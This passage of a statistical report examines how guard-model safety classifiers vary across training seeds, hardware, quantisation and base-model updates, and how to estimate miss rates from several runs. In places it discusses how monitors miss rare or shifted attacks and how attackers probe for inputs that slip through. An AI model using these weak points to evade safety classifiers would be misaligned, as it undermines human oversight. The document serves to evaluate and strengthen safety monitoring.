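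To test whether reusing a seed reproduces a model's failures, they repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Models built on the original and the two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same text, the average was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a run. The repeats ran on different hardware from the original, but the two repeats correlated with each other at only 0.851, so the hardware change explains little. Apparently, graphics-card variation that no seed controls was enough to change which failures a repeat produced. A developer who wants to keep a tested checkpoint therefore has to save its weights.

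In BERT, the fine-tuning seed mattered more than the pretraining seed, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found for chatbots. Sellam and colleagues found that two runs differing only in fine-tuning seed disagreed on 6.4% of examples in the standard test, and that changing the pretraining seed as well added only 3.5 percentage points. Differences between the experiments could explain this. BERT's fine-tuning seed also set the starting weights of the output layer, whereas the later seed in Chang and colleagues' work changed only the order of examples. Sellam and colleagues also counted changed labels, while Chang and colleagues compared failure rates after removing sampling noise. A guard model with a new output layer is more like the BERT runs, and one that writes its verdict in words is more like the chatbots. Either way, most developers start from one published base model, so their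 seeds affect only the fine-tuning.

### Why guard models look stable

Safety classifiers for chatbots, often called guard models, look much steadier than these results would suggest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, an eight-billion-parameter guard model that writes an argument for each possible verdict before choosing one. Its successor LR-GUARD, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), does most of this reasoning without writing it out. The researchers trained each design on three datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and tested every model on all three datasets.

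The standard deviation of F1 across seeds, on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 0.10 to 1.08 for ARBITER and from 0.15 to 1.05 for LR-GUARD. Of the 18 standard deviations, 16 were below 0.9. The two largest came from testing a model on a different dataset from its training data, which fits the pattern McCoy and colleagues found, though the variation here was far smaller.

F1 can be this stable even when the number of misses varies widely between runs. The ten runs of the invented recipe A had between 0 and 12 misses. Suppose the test set also contains 2,000 acceptable cases and every run falsely blocks 20 of them. The best runs would have an F1 of 99.50 and the worst 99.20. The standard deviation over the ten runs would be 0.10, equal to the smallest value for ARBITER. Recipe B's would be about 0.03, so a developer who looked only at F1 would call both recipes stable.

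F1 can also hide a change in misses when false blocks change in the opposite direction. If a seed makes a model slightly more likely to block, misses fall and false blocks rise, and the two effects on F1 partly cancel. The published results for ARBITER and LR-GUARD on two further test sets show how little F1 reveals about misses and false blocks. The counts here are calculated from the published percentages and test set sizes.

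| Test set | Model | Misses | False blocks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | ARBITER | 6 of 200 | 12 of 250 | 95.57 |
| XSTest | LR-GUARD | 9 of 200 | 10 of 250 | 95.26 |
| WildJailbreak | ARBITER | 77 of 2,000 | 16 of 210 | 97.64 |
| WildJailbreak | LR-GUARD | 66 of 2,000 | 19 of 210 | 97.85 |

On XSTest, LR-GUARD had 50% more misses than ARBITER, but its F1 was only 0.31 lower. On WildJailbreak, the two differed by 11 misses and by 0.21 in F1. These comparisons are between two designs, not two seeds of one design, but F1 often varied by more than these amounts between seeds.

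The misses in these tests are also mostly not catastrophic. On the test set of WildGuardMix, one of the three training datasets, ARBITER missed 103 of 754 unsafe prompts and falsely blocked 60 acceptable ones, for an F1 of 88.87. With ten more misses and 13 fewer false blocks, its F1 would be 88.90. If five of the 103 misses would have caused severe harm, another seed could raise that to ten without changing the total.

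Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much F1 varies between seeds. If F1 is normally distributed across seeds, an observed standard deviation of 0.20 from three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 1.26 for the true standard deviation. Three runs can also miss bad checkpoints altogether. If a fifth of all seeds produce one, as in recipe A, the chance of this is 51%.

On WildGuardMix, the steady F1 means that the number of misses could not have doubled between seeds, because even a drop to zero false blocks would not have made up for it. But a steady F1 doesn't rule out changes in a handful of severe misses. Islam and colleagues give miss rates for only one seed of LR-GUARD. Their miss rates for ARBITER also seem to come from a single run, since the F1 scores printed with them differ from the three-seed averages. They must have had the miss counts for each seed when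 they computed F1, and those counts would show how much the misses varied.

The evidence that catastrophic misses in guard models are unstable is therefore indirect. BERT runs with nearly equal scores can differ enormously on a kind of case that is rare in training, and the 150 chatbots show that models with the same safety training can fail on different prompts. Neither result measures how much the error count varies for a guard model that misses one dangerous case in a thousand. Even where counts are available, as in Teke's name check, a developer still has to work out how much of the spread is noise.

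### Sampling and hardware

Some variation appears without any retraining. Larsen measured how often the sampling seed changes a chatbot's response to the same prompt, testing each temperature separately. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts produced different outcomes across five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. For one model, the judge alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes.

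Rounding should affect a veto model that computes a single score less than it affected these chatbots. When a chatbot writes a long answer, one changed word can alter everything after it. A single score has no later text to alter, so rounding should change the veto decision only when the score is very close to the threshold.

The changes were also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses fell into the same category. 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests responses vary mostly where the rules are unclear. But with only 15 self-harm requests, the true share that are unstable could be as high as 18%. Larsen also used plainly worded requests, and the dangerous cases that matter most to a veto model may be disguised.

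### Compressed weights and altered input

Developers often quantise a model before deployment, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This slightly changes every weight and every score. Teke found that a 4-bit version of an earlier checkpoint gave different answers even at temperature 0, while an 8-bit version of the released model gave the same answers as the original on eight test prompts. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues (2024) in which 2-bit models were easier to break than 4-bit or 8-bit ones.

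These results are for chatbots, so they don't show how many extra misses quantisation would cause in a safety classifier. That would depend on how many dangerous cases score just above the threshold. For a run with no misses, such as run 1 of the invented recipe A, the developer can't tell from the count whether the model narrowly blocked 2 dangerous cases or 200. The developer can find out by comparing scores on the same cases before and after quantisation, and should test the version that will be deployed.

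Software splits text into short pieces called tokens before a language model reads it, and changing how the text is split can change the output even when the model's weights stay the same. Teke replaced the splitting rule used in training with a standard one that treats Turkish apostrophes differently, and two of six answers to prompts with apostrophes changed. A veto model could make the same kind of error if it runs on different software than it was tested on.

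### Updates to the model underneath

Some safety classifiers take embeddings as input instead of text. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate language model uses to represent text, and the classifier's scores can become meaningless if that model changes. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's embeddings, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the embeddings of the test comments without retraining the classifier.

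The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. An operator who monitored only confidence might not have noticed that the classifier had stopped working.

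Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.02 as turning the embeddings by about 1°, but their formula implies a turn of about 31°, which is not a small change. The formula adds noise separately to each of an embedding's 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, while the embedding has a length of 1.

Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they shifted every embedding by the same small amount in the same direction. This is puzzling because such a shift adds nearly the same amount to every score, so it should barely change their order, and AUC depends only on that order. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that real updates may not resemble their noise. The experiment does not reliably show how large a change is safe, but it is a good reason to retest a classifier after its underlying model changes. The same applies to a guard model whose verdicts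 such a classifier corrects.

Some evidence comes from real changes in pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who varied only the last 1% of the text in one pretraining run and gave the resulting models identical further training. The models then differed in what they refused. Together with the correlation of 0.811 between separate pretraining runs on the same text, this suggests that a guard model rebuilt on a new base model may miss different cases even if the fine-tuning recipe and the average score stay the same, so the developer would have to count the misses again.

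## Is the difference between seeds real or an accident of the test set?

When two runs of the same training recipe get different test scores, one may have a higher true error rate and make more errors in use. Or the two may have equal true error rates but fail on different cases, and their scores differ because the test set happens to contain more of the cases that one of them fails on. For ordinary image classifiers, the second explanation accounts for nearly all of the difference. Jordan (2023) gives the main evidence in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. In the paper's first version, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), Jordan called variation between runs "harmless and inevitable".

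### Lucky on one half, average on the other

For each of four training lengths, Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed between runs. After the longest training (64 passes through the data), average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some runs were really better, those that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. After short training, the runs that did well on the first half did stay ahead on the second, so the experiment could detect real differences.

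Errors on different test images were close to independent, meaning that a run that failed on one image was about as likely as other runs to fail on another. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly, so independence predicts that 21.97% got both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Among almost 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the prediction by more than 2 percentage points.

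Under independence, a run is like a series of coin flips, one per case, each with its own bias. The number of errors then varies between runs by

variance of the error count = Σ ε(1 − ε)

where the sum runs over all test cases. This predicted a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. A binomial calculation with one common error rate would predict about 2.5 times the observed variance. It treats all images as equally hard, when in fact nearly every run gets most of them right, and those images contribute almost nothing to the variation.

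### Estimating the variation in the true rate

If some runs are truly worse than others, they fail on more cases of every sort, so errors on different cases tend to occur in the same runs. The variance of the error count is the sum of each case's own variance, ε(1 − ε), plus the covariances between all pairs of cases. Jordan proves that the variance of the true rate equals the average covariance between two randomly drawn cases. Subtracting the cases' own variances from the total therefore isolates the real differences:

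variance of the true rate = [variance of the error count − Σ ε(1 − ε)] ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

This estimate is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many test sets drawn from the same distribution. Any single estimate can be too high or too low, and even negative. With only a few runs, the sum needs a small correction, so that a case that c of R runs get wrong adds c(R − c) ÷ [R(R − 1)].

For the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the estimated standard deviation was 0.033 points for the true rate and 0.149 for the test score, so real differences made up only about 5% of the variance in test scores. Harmless variation still makes recipes hard to compare. Jordan (2024) calculates in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* that confirming an improvement of 0.02 points would take about 133 runs.

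### A formula for total error, not for misses

Jordan also explains why test scores must vary even when true rates don't. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, had found that the runs of a recipe are roughly calibrated as a group. For example, among the images that 30% to 40% of runs call a cat, about 30% to 40% are cats.

Now take a classifier with two labels, dangerous and acceptable, and consider the cases that a share q of runs label as dangerous. If the runs are calibrated, a share q of these cases are dangerous, and 1 − q of the runs miss each of them. The other 1 − q of the cases are acceptable, and q of the runs block each of them. The average error rate on these cases is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance of each case's error across runs is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. If the true rate hardly varies, it follows that

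variance of the test error rate ≈ overall error rate ÷ (2n)

Jordan checked this on 511 binary classification tasks, one for each way of splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The predictions fit almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

The formula applies to total error and isn't suitable for misses at a chosen threshold. Its derivation assumes that misses and false blocks are equally common, each with probability q(1 − q). A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more dangerous cases deliberately makes misses rarer and false blocks more common. A test set of only dangerous cases also can't be calibrated in this sense, because all of the cases that 90% of runs block are dangerous, while calibration requires 90%. For both invented recipes, the formula would give a variance of 1.2 misses, half the mean count. Recipe B's variance is also 1.2, but only by coincidence.

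Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, dispute how far the calibration holds. They found that it gets worse as runs disagree more, even on data like the training data, and that checking it on new data requires labels. On a harder task with 100 image classes and little training data, Jiang and colleagues themselves found that runs differing only in data order got 67.9% of images wrong but disagreed on only 58.8%. Calibration would make those two figures equal. These findings weaken the formula for total error, but they don't affect the split-half experiment or the estimate of true-rate variance, because neither assumes calibration.

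### Testing the invented recipes

The independence formula gives a simple test for miss counts. Since ε(1 − ε) is never larger than ε, the variance from independent errors can't exceed the sum of the ε values, which is the mean number of misses per run. If the miss counts from several runs on a shared test set have a variance much larger than their mean, independent errors can't explain the variation.

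| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean misses per run | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Variance of the miss count | 15.8 | 1.2 |
| Most that independent errors could explain | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Estimated standard deviation of the true rate | 0.18–0.19 points | 0–0.04 points |

Recipe A's variance exceeds the limit by 13.4, which implies that the true number of misses varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.7. In 2,000 cases, that is about 0.18 percentage points, more than A's average miss rate of 0.12%. Ten runs are few, but chance is not a plausible explanation. If the errors were independent and the ten runs had 24 misses between them, the probability that any run would have twelve or more is below one in 100,000. Chance alone could explain recipe B's spread. The two recipes are equally safe on average, but A's miss rate depends heavily on the seed, while B's runs are close to interchangeable.

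The ranges in the last row of the table depend on how much the runs' misses overlap, which the counts alone don't reveal. Cochran's Q is a formal test that uses the overlap. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, explains it as an extension of a standard test for two classifiers to three or more on the same cases. *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (2012) gives the formula, which for misses becomes

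Q = K(K − 1) × Σ (R − M/K)² ÷ Σ C(K − C)

Here K is the number of runs, R is the number of misses in each run, M is the total number of misses and C is the number of runs that miss each case. With ten equally good runs, Q would exceed 16.9 about 5% of the time. If no two runs miss the same case, Q is 59.3 for recipe A and 4.3 for recipe B. More overlap raises Q, but B's counts allow a Q of at most 16.7. The 16.9 cutoff is an approximation that fails for small tables. A developer can instead shuffle, for each case, which runs missed it, and count how often the shuffled data give a Q at least as large as the real one.

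The estimate for recipe A assumes the test cases are independent draws. If run 8's twelve misses were twelve versions of one attack, the run would still have a gap that other runs lack, but the estimate would count it twelve times. Treating each group of near-duplicates as one case avoids this.

A small spread between runs also doesn't mean that the miss rate is well known. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's predictions from the noise that comes from which questions a test contains, and notes that varying the seed on a fixed test shows only the first. If recipe B's runs tend to miss the same cases, its ten runs might average one miss, or four, on a different set of 2,000 cases.

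### Errors that persist and errors that flip

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, counted how many errors were common to every run and how many varied with the seed. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to choose which of three statements about a picture was true. They trained it with three new seeds for each of several training set sizes and tested every run on the same 1,000 items. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

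| Training items | Errors in each run | Wrong in all three runs | Wrong in at least one | Observed variance | Variance expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 39, 39, 41 | 27 | 53 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 2,348 | 43, 41, 37 | 26 | 55 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| 2,600 | 38, 44, 40 | 23 | 60 | 9.3 | 12.3 |

The observed variance never exceeds what independent errors would produce, so these runs give no sign of real differences in quality. That supports Jordan's view in a modern fine-tuned model, although three runs per size could show only a large difference. The record of individual cases matters because the mean error count, about 40, gives only a very loose upper limit on the variance. Most errors recur across runs, and a case that every run gets wrong adds nothing to the variance.

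The two runs with 39 errors each still gave different answers on 17 items. Across twelve runs, which differed in training size as well as seed, 92.0% of items were classified correctly every time, 1.8% were misclassified every time and 6.2% varied. Hoque and Hossain had first trained once at each size, and the number of errors fell from 49 to 35 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 items. With new seeds, the average was 39.7 errors at 2,000 items and 40.7 at 2,600, so the apparent benefit of more data had come from the seed.

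Retraining a veto model with another seed won't remove a miss that persists across seeds, but better training data might. A miss that flips between seeds may disappear in the next run while a new one appears elsewhere. Four of the ten runs of the invented recipe A had no misses, so no test case was missed in all ten. Recipe B could have at most one test case that every run missed, because runs 1 and 7 had only one miss each. If it has one, every checkpoint the recipe produces may have the same gap, however steady the miss counts look.

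### When the differences are real

Jordan found two exceptions to the reassuring result. The first is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Almost all the variation in the smaller model came from the test set, but in the larger model almost all of it was real. The table compares them with the image classifiers, including networks trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The last column is the square of the ratio between the two standard deviations.

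| Model and test | Standard deviation of test score (points) | Standard deviation of true rate (points) | Real share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Instability can grow without much change in the spread of test scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the estimated variance of the true rate rose fivefold, but the standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 test score rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

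Larger and newer models can be unstable too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item test. Part of the drop came from formatting, since the low-scoring run omitted the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. A veto model that writes its verdict in words could fail in the same way. On the logic questions, one change of seed cut the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on false and undecidable statements stayed the same. A similar collapse on a veto model's "dangerous" label would be disastrous. With only three runs, though, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the overall score is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

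The differences among the 150 chatbots described earlier also seem to be real. Chang and colleagues estimate that changing only the order of the safety training gave a model's average failure rate a standard deviation of 2.1 points, or 1.8 with a different automated judge. If failures were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points on 1,000 prompts, and less on the larger set they used.

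A recipe's runs sometimes fall into distinct groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes tasks where some seeds produce a network that succeeds and others produce one that fails, such as adding longer numbers than those in the training data. Recipe A's counts look similar, with eight runs between 0 and 2 and the other two at 7 and 12, so an average describes neither group well.

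### Test data unlike the training data

The second exception is shifted data. Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet networks on other collections of images. On new photographs gathered to match the originals, the networks' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.071 points. On sketches of the same objects it was 0.257, more than seven times the figure for the original test. With that much variation, the best and worst of 50 runs would differ on average by over a point on sketches. Jordan doesn't know why the variation grows. Runs that did well on sketches did no better than others on ObjectNet, another shifted collection, so there was no sign that some runs were more robust in general.

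Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated the split-half experiment for certified robustness. An input counts as certified if a program can prove that no change below a given size will alter the network's label. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and stopped each one once its accuracy reached 99.4%. At one size of change, the average network was certified on 54.3% of inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Networks certified on more of one half of the inputs also tended to be certified on more of the other half, with correlations from 96.6% to 98.9%. The large differences in robustness between these almost equally accurate networks were therefore real, rather than an accident of which inputs were tested.

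For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the correlations were lower, from 31.1% to 83.4%. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on one test set may not do well on new data. Ten runs are too few to settle this, since a correlation of 31.1% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −40% to 79%. But they have good reason to doubt that Jordan's result extends to robustness, which matters for a veto model because attackers can alter their inputs until one gets through.

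Catastrophic misses may fall under both exceptions, since many safety classifiers are fine-tuned large models and the most severe dangers may be rare in their training data. Attackers also look for inputs unlike those the model has seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one guard model's accuracy fell from 91% on public test prompts to 34% on 145 new ones. This result comes from a single checkpoint, so it shows how far accuracy can fall on new prompts but not how much seeds would differ on them.

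### A large swing on a small share of traffic

A stable average can hide a large difference between runs on a rare kind of case, as McCoy and colleagues showed with BERT. If such cases make up a share w of traffic, and the runs' error rates on them have a standard deviation of s, they add only w × s to the standard deviation of the overall error rate. Suppose one kind of attack makes up 0.1% of traffic, and half the runs miss one in six of these attacks while the other half miss five in six. Then s is 33 percentage points, but the attacks add only 0.033 points to the standard deviation of the overall error rate, as much as all the real variation Jordan found in CIFAR-10. Among a million actions, the better runs would let about 167 of these attacks through and the worse ones about 833.

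CIFAR-10 probably contains no such group. The group would consist of about ten test images, and for every pair of them, the share of runs that got both right would differ by 11 points from the share expected if errors were independent. Jordan found only five pairs in the whole test set that differed by more than 2 points. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, and the traffic that reaches a veto model is much less evenly distributed.

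Differences between seeds within small groups also appear in fairness research. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews experiments in which changing only the seed greatly altered how a model's results compared between groups of people. Some of that variation is noise, because rates measured on small groups are imprecise. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) compares runs by their scores before any threshold is applied, which can reveal differences between equally accurate runs. Comparing all the scores together could still miss a change in one case in a thousand.

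A more direct check is to look for dangerous cases that the same runs miss. For the invented recipe A, a developer would check whether the seven cases that run 4 missed and the twelve that run 8 missed overlap, or at least involve the same kind of attack. This works only if the test set contains several cases of that kind. If an attack makes up 0.05% of dangerous cases, a random test set of 2,000 of them has a 74% chance of containing at most one example.

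## How should results from several runs be combined, and how many runs are needed?

The ten runs of the invented recipe A had 24 misses in 20,000 tests. Treating these as 20,000 independent trials with one common miss rate gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.08% to 0.18%. This interval may be a poor guide to the miss rate of the next checkpoint trained with recipe A. Of the ten runs, only run 5 had an observed rate inside it, while seven were below it and two were far above.

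The pooled interval estimates the recipe's average miss rate, not the next run's, and it is too narrow even for the average because it ignores variation between runs. Run 8's twelve misses came from a single set of weights, so they are much weaker evidence about the recipe than twelve misses from twelve runs would be. If each run counts as one observation, recipe A averages 2.4 misses per run with a standard deviation of 4.0, and the usual 95% interval for its average miss rate is zero to 0.26%. In their Greek fine-tuning project, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that training runs varied roughly twice as much as the usual error bar, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

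### A model with two levels

Suppose that each run first draws a true miss rate from the recipe's distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then misses each of n test cases with that probability. The number of misses then has

variance of the miss count = n × μ × (1 − μ) + n × (n − 1) × σ²

The first term is noise from the finite test, and the second comes from real differences between runs. The second term grows with the square of n, so it dominates in a large enough test.

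Predicting how often a run will be clean or very bad also requires assuming a shape for the distribution of true rates. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and makes the miss counts beta-binomial. Their variance is the ordinary binomial variance multiplied by the design effect, now calculated with runs as the groups instead of sets of near-duplicates. For recipe A, the correlation between two verdicts from the same run is only 0.0028, but with 2,000 cases per run the design effect is 6.6. The 20,000 verdicts therefore estimate the recipe's average about as precisely as 3,000 independent verdicts would.

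Ignoring such a correlation can produce intervals that exclude the true error rate. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge 250 answers ten times each, under three different prompts. They estimated how often each model accepted a wrong answer, which is a judge's equivalent of a miss rate. In all 42 settings, the 95% intervals from a binomial model excluded the rate computed from human labels. In the half of those settings where right and wrong answers were about equally common, intervals from a beta-binomial model contained that rate 90% of the time. The repeats were new samples from fixed models rather than new training runs, but the statistical mistake is the same.

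When misses are rare, the negative binomial distribution gives almost the same results with simpler formulas. It assumes that a run's expected number of misses follows a gamma distribution and that the observed number varies around it as a Poisson count. With mean M and dispersion parameter d,

variance = M + M² ÷ d, so d = M² ÷ (variance − M)

A small d means large differences between runs, and as d grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. For recipe A, d is 2.4² ÷ (15.8 − 2.4), or about 0.43. The probability of a clean result is (1 + M ÷ d)^(−d).

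| Misses in 2,000 cases | Runs of recipe A | Negative binomial | Poisson with the same mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 10 | 44.5% | 9% |
| 7 or more | 2 of 10 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 12 or more | 1 of 10 | 4% | under 0.001% |

Under the fitted distribution, the next run's true rate has an even chance of being below 0.05%, less than half the recipe's average, and a 12% chance of being above 0.3%. Recipe B's counts vary less than a Poisson distribution would predict, so the formula gives a negative d, which has no meaning. The data give no reason to use anything more complicated than a single common rate for B.

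### How far to trust a fit to ten runs

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of d. For recipe A, a 95% likelihood interval for d is about 0.13 to 1.5. With the mean held at 2.4, the predicted share of clean runs then ranges from 24% to 68%. The mean is also uncertain. Without run 8, it would fall from 2.4 to 1.3, although d would barely change.

The assumed shape of the distribution across runs matters most for the worst runs, where there is least evidence. Suppose that recipe A produces two kinds of run, 80% of them with 0.6 expected misses and 20% with 9.5. This model predicts clean results 43% of the time, almost the same as the negative binomial, and ten runs are too few to distinguish the two models. But the two-kind model puts 20% of runs above a true miss rate of 0.3% and none above 1%, while the negative binomial puts 12% above 0.3% and about one run in 170 above 1%. A developer should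 not rely on either model to estimate how bad a rare bad run could be.

A fitted distribution can also improve the estimate for a single checkpoint. Under the beta-binomial model, the expected true rate of a checkpoint is

(α + misses) ÷ (α + β + n)

where α and β are the parameters of the beta distribution, here 0.43 and 355.5. Run 1, with no misses, has an expected rate of 0.018% and a 95% upper limit of 0.07%, about half the 0.15% that its own test supports. The estimate for run 8 falls only from 0.60% to 0.53%. The gain for run 1 comes from knowing that many of the recipe's runs are good, so it is only as reliable as the fit. If d were 1.5, run 1's expected rate would be 0.046%.

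### When all runs share one test set

The two-level model treats each run as if it had its own fresh sample of cases. In practice developers test every run on the same cases, which statisticians call a crossed design. With R runs and n cases,

variance of the average miss rate = (run variance ÷ R) + (case variance ÷ n) + (remaining variance ÷ (R × n))

The case variance is large when some cases are hard for every run. Training more runs doesn't reduce it, because every run is tested on the same cases, which may happen to be unusually easy or hard.

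The miss counts alone aren't enough to determine how much uncertainty comes from the choice of test cases. Recipe B's 24 misses could be on 24 different cases or on as few as four, if all ten runs missed the first case, eight the second, four the third and two the fourth. With 24 different cases, the choice of test cases would give B's average miss rate a standard error of 0.024 percentage points, about the same as pooling all the verdicts would give. With four cases, the standard error would be 0.068 points, nearly three times as large.

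Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* for 16 language models, which answered each of 99 programming problems five times per prompt. A pooled binomial interval was about half as wide as needed for claims about new problems. For claims about the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as needed, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty as random noise. With intervals that accounted for these differences, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking of models were too close to separate.

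Researchers therefore have to make clear whether a claim concerns one test set or all the cases it represents. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) reanalysed 25 BERT runs on a test of whether film reviews are positive. The average run got 92% of the items right, and 82% of the items were ones that all 25 runs got right. Because the runs agreed so often, their scores varied less than binomial noise would suggest. A researcher who confused the two kinds of claim and added that noise to the observed variation would plan for 20 runs per method instead of five to compare two methods on that test.

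### Resampling runs and cases together

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the data at hand. Sellam and colleagues extended it to crossed designs with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. For a veto model, the data form a table with one row per run and one column per dangerous case, and each cell records whether that run missed that case. For recipe A, the method works as follows:

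1. Draw ten rows at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 2,000 columns in the same way.
3. Average the selected cells to get a miss rate.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare two recipes, the developer uses the same columns for both in each repetition but draws rows separately for each recipe. If the runs come in matched pairs, such as two fine-tuning methods applied to the same pretrained copies, the developer must also use matching rows. If each pretrained copy has several fine-tuned versions, the developer averages over those versions and resamples the copies, because versions of the same copy are not independent.

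Sellam and colleagues demonstrated the method on gender bias in BERT. They compared two ways of training on text with swapped pronouns, using 25 runs of each and sentences about 60 occupations. One way of training seemed to reduce bias more, with an average score of 0.192 compared with 0.256. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The apparently strong evidence therefore depended on treating the 60 occupations as the only ones that mattered.

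The joint bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai in which run-to-run variation dominated, its nominal 95% intervals from two runs per method contained the true difference 84% of the time, or 73% when the runs' scores on individual items were more alike. When the scores were less alike, coverage rose to 94–95% with five to eight runs. Resampling only the test items gave coverage of about 53% regardless of the number of runs. For two or three runs, Knopov and Shvai recommend an ordinary t interval with one score per run.

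Resampling also handles rare bad runs poorly. About 11% of resamples of recipe A would contain neither run 4 nor run 8, and none could contain a run worse than run 8. If all ten runs had been clean, every resample would be clean too, and the interval would have zero width.

### Training seeds and generation seeds

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, varied both the training seed and the generation seed, which fixes the random choices made while generating a picture. They trained one version of an image generator on about eight million pictures, of which a safety classifier had flagged 1.21% as unsafe, and another version without the flagged pictures, using five training seeds for each. Every model generated pictures for the same 10,000 prompts with each of five generation seeds, and the classifier counted the unsafe pictures, which gave 25 unsafe rates per version.

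| Training pictures | Average unsafe rate | Standard deviation of the 25 rates (points) | Share of variance from training seed | Share from generation seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21% flagged unsafe | 21.8% | 0.65 | 6.1% | 49.8% |
| None flagged unsafe | 17.7% | 2.68 | 54.5% | 23.2% |

The rest of the variance came from particular combinations of the two seeds. Removing the unsafe pictures lowered the average but quadrupled the spread, mainly because of two training seeds. The training seed's share of the variance can therefore differ between recipes for the same type of model, so a developer can't carry it over from one recipe to another.

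These shares need some correction because they appear to be based on the variance of the seeds' averages, which still contain some of the other noise. A standard analysis of variance on the published rates gives the training seed a share of zero for the first version and about 40% for the second. The published grid may also contain a copying error. For both versions, its first row and first column contain the same five rates in the same order, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

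Friedrich and colleagues also computed their confidence intervals as if the 25 rates were independent, which gave 16.7% to 18.8% for the filtered version. Using one average per training seed gives 15.3% to 20.1%, an interval more than twice as wide. The wider interval is still below the other version's range of about 21.6% to 22.0%, so their conclusion that filtering reduces unsafe output holds.

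### A bound that assumes no shape

A developer can use the worst observed run to bound a fraction of future runs without assuming a distribution. If R runs have independent seeds, the probability that they all fall in the best fraction q of the runs the recipe could produce is q^R. Otherwise, at least one run falls outside that fraction, and the worst observed run is at least as bad as every run in it. So with confidence 1 − q^R, at least a fraction q of future runs will be no worse than the worst one observed. For 95% confidence, q = 0.05^(1/R).

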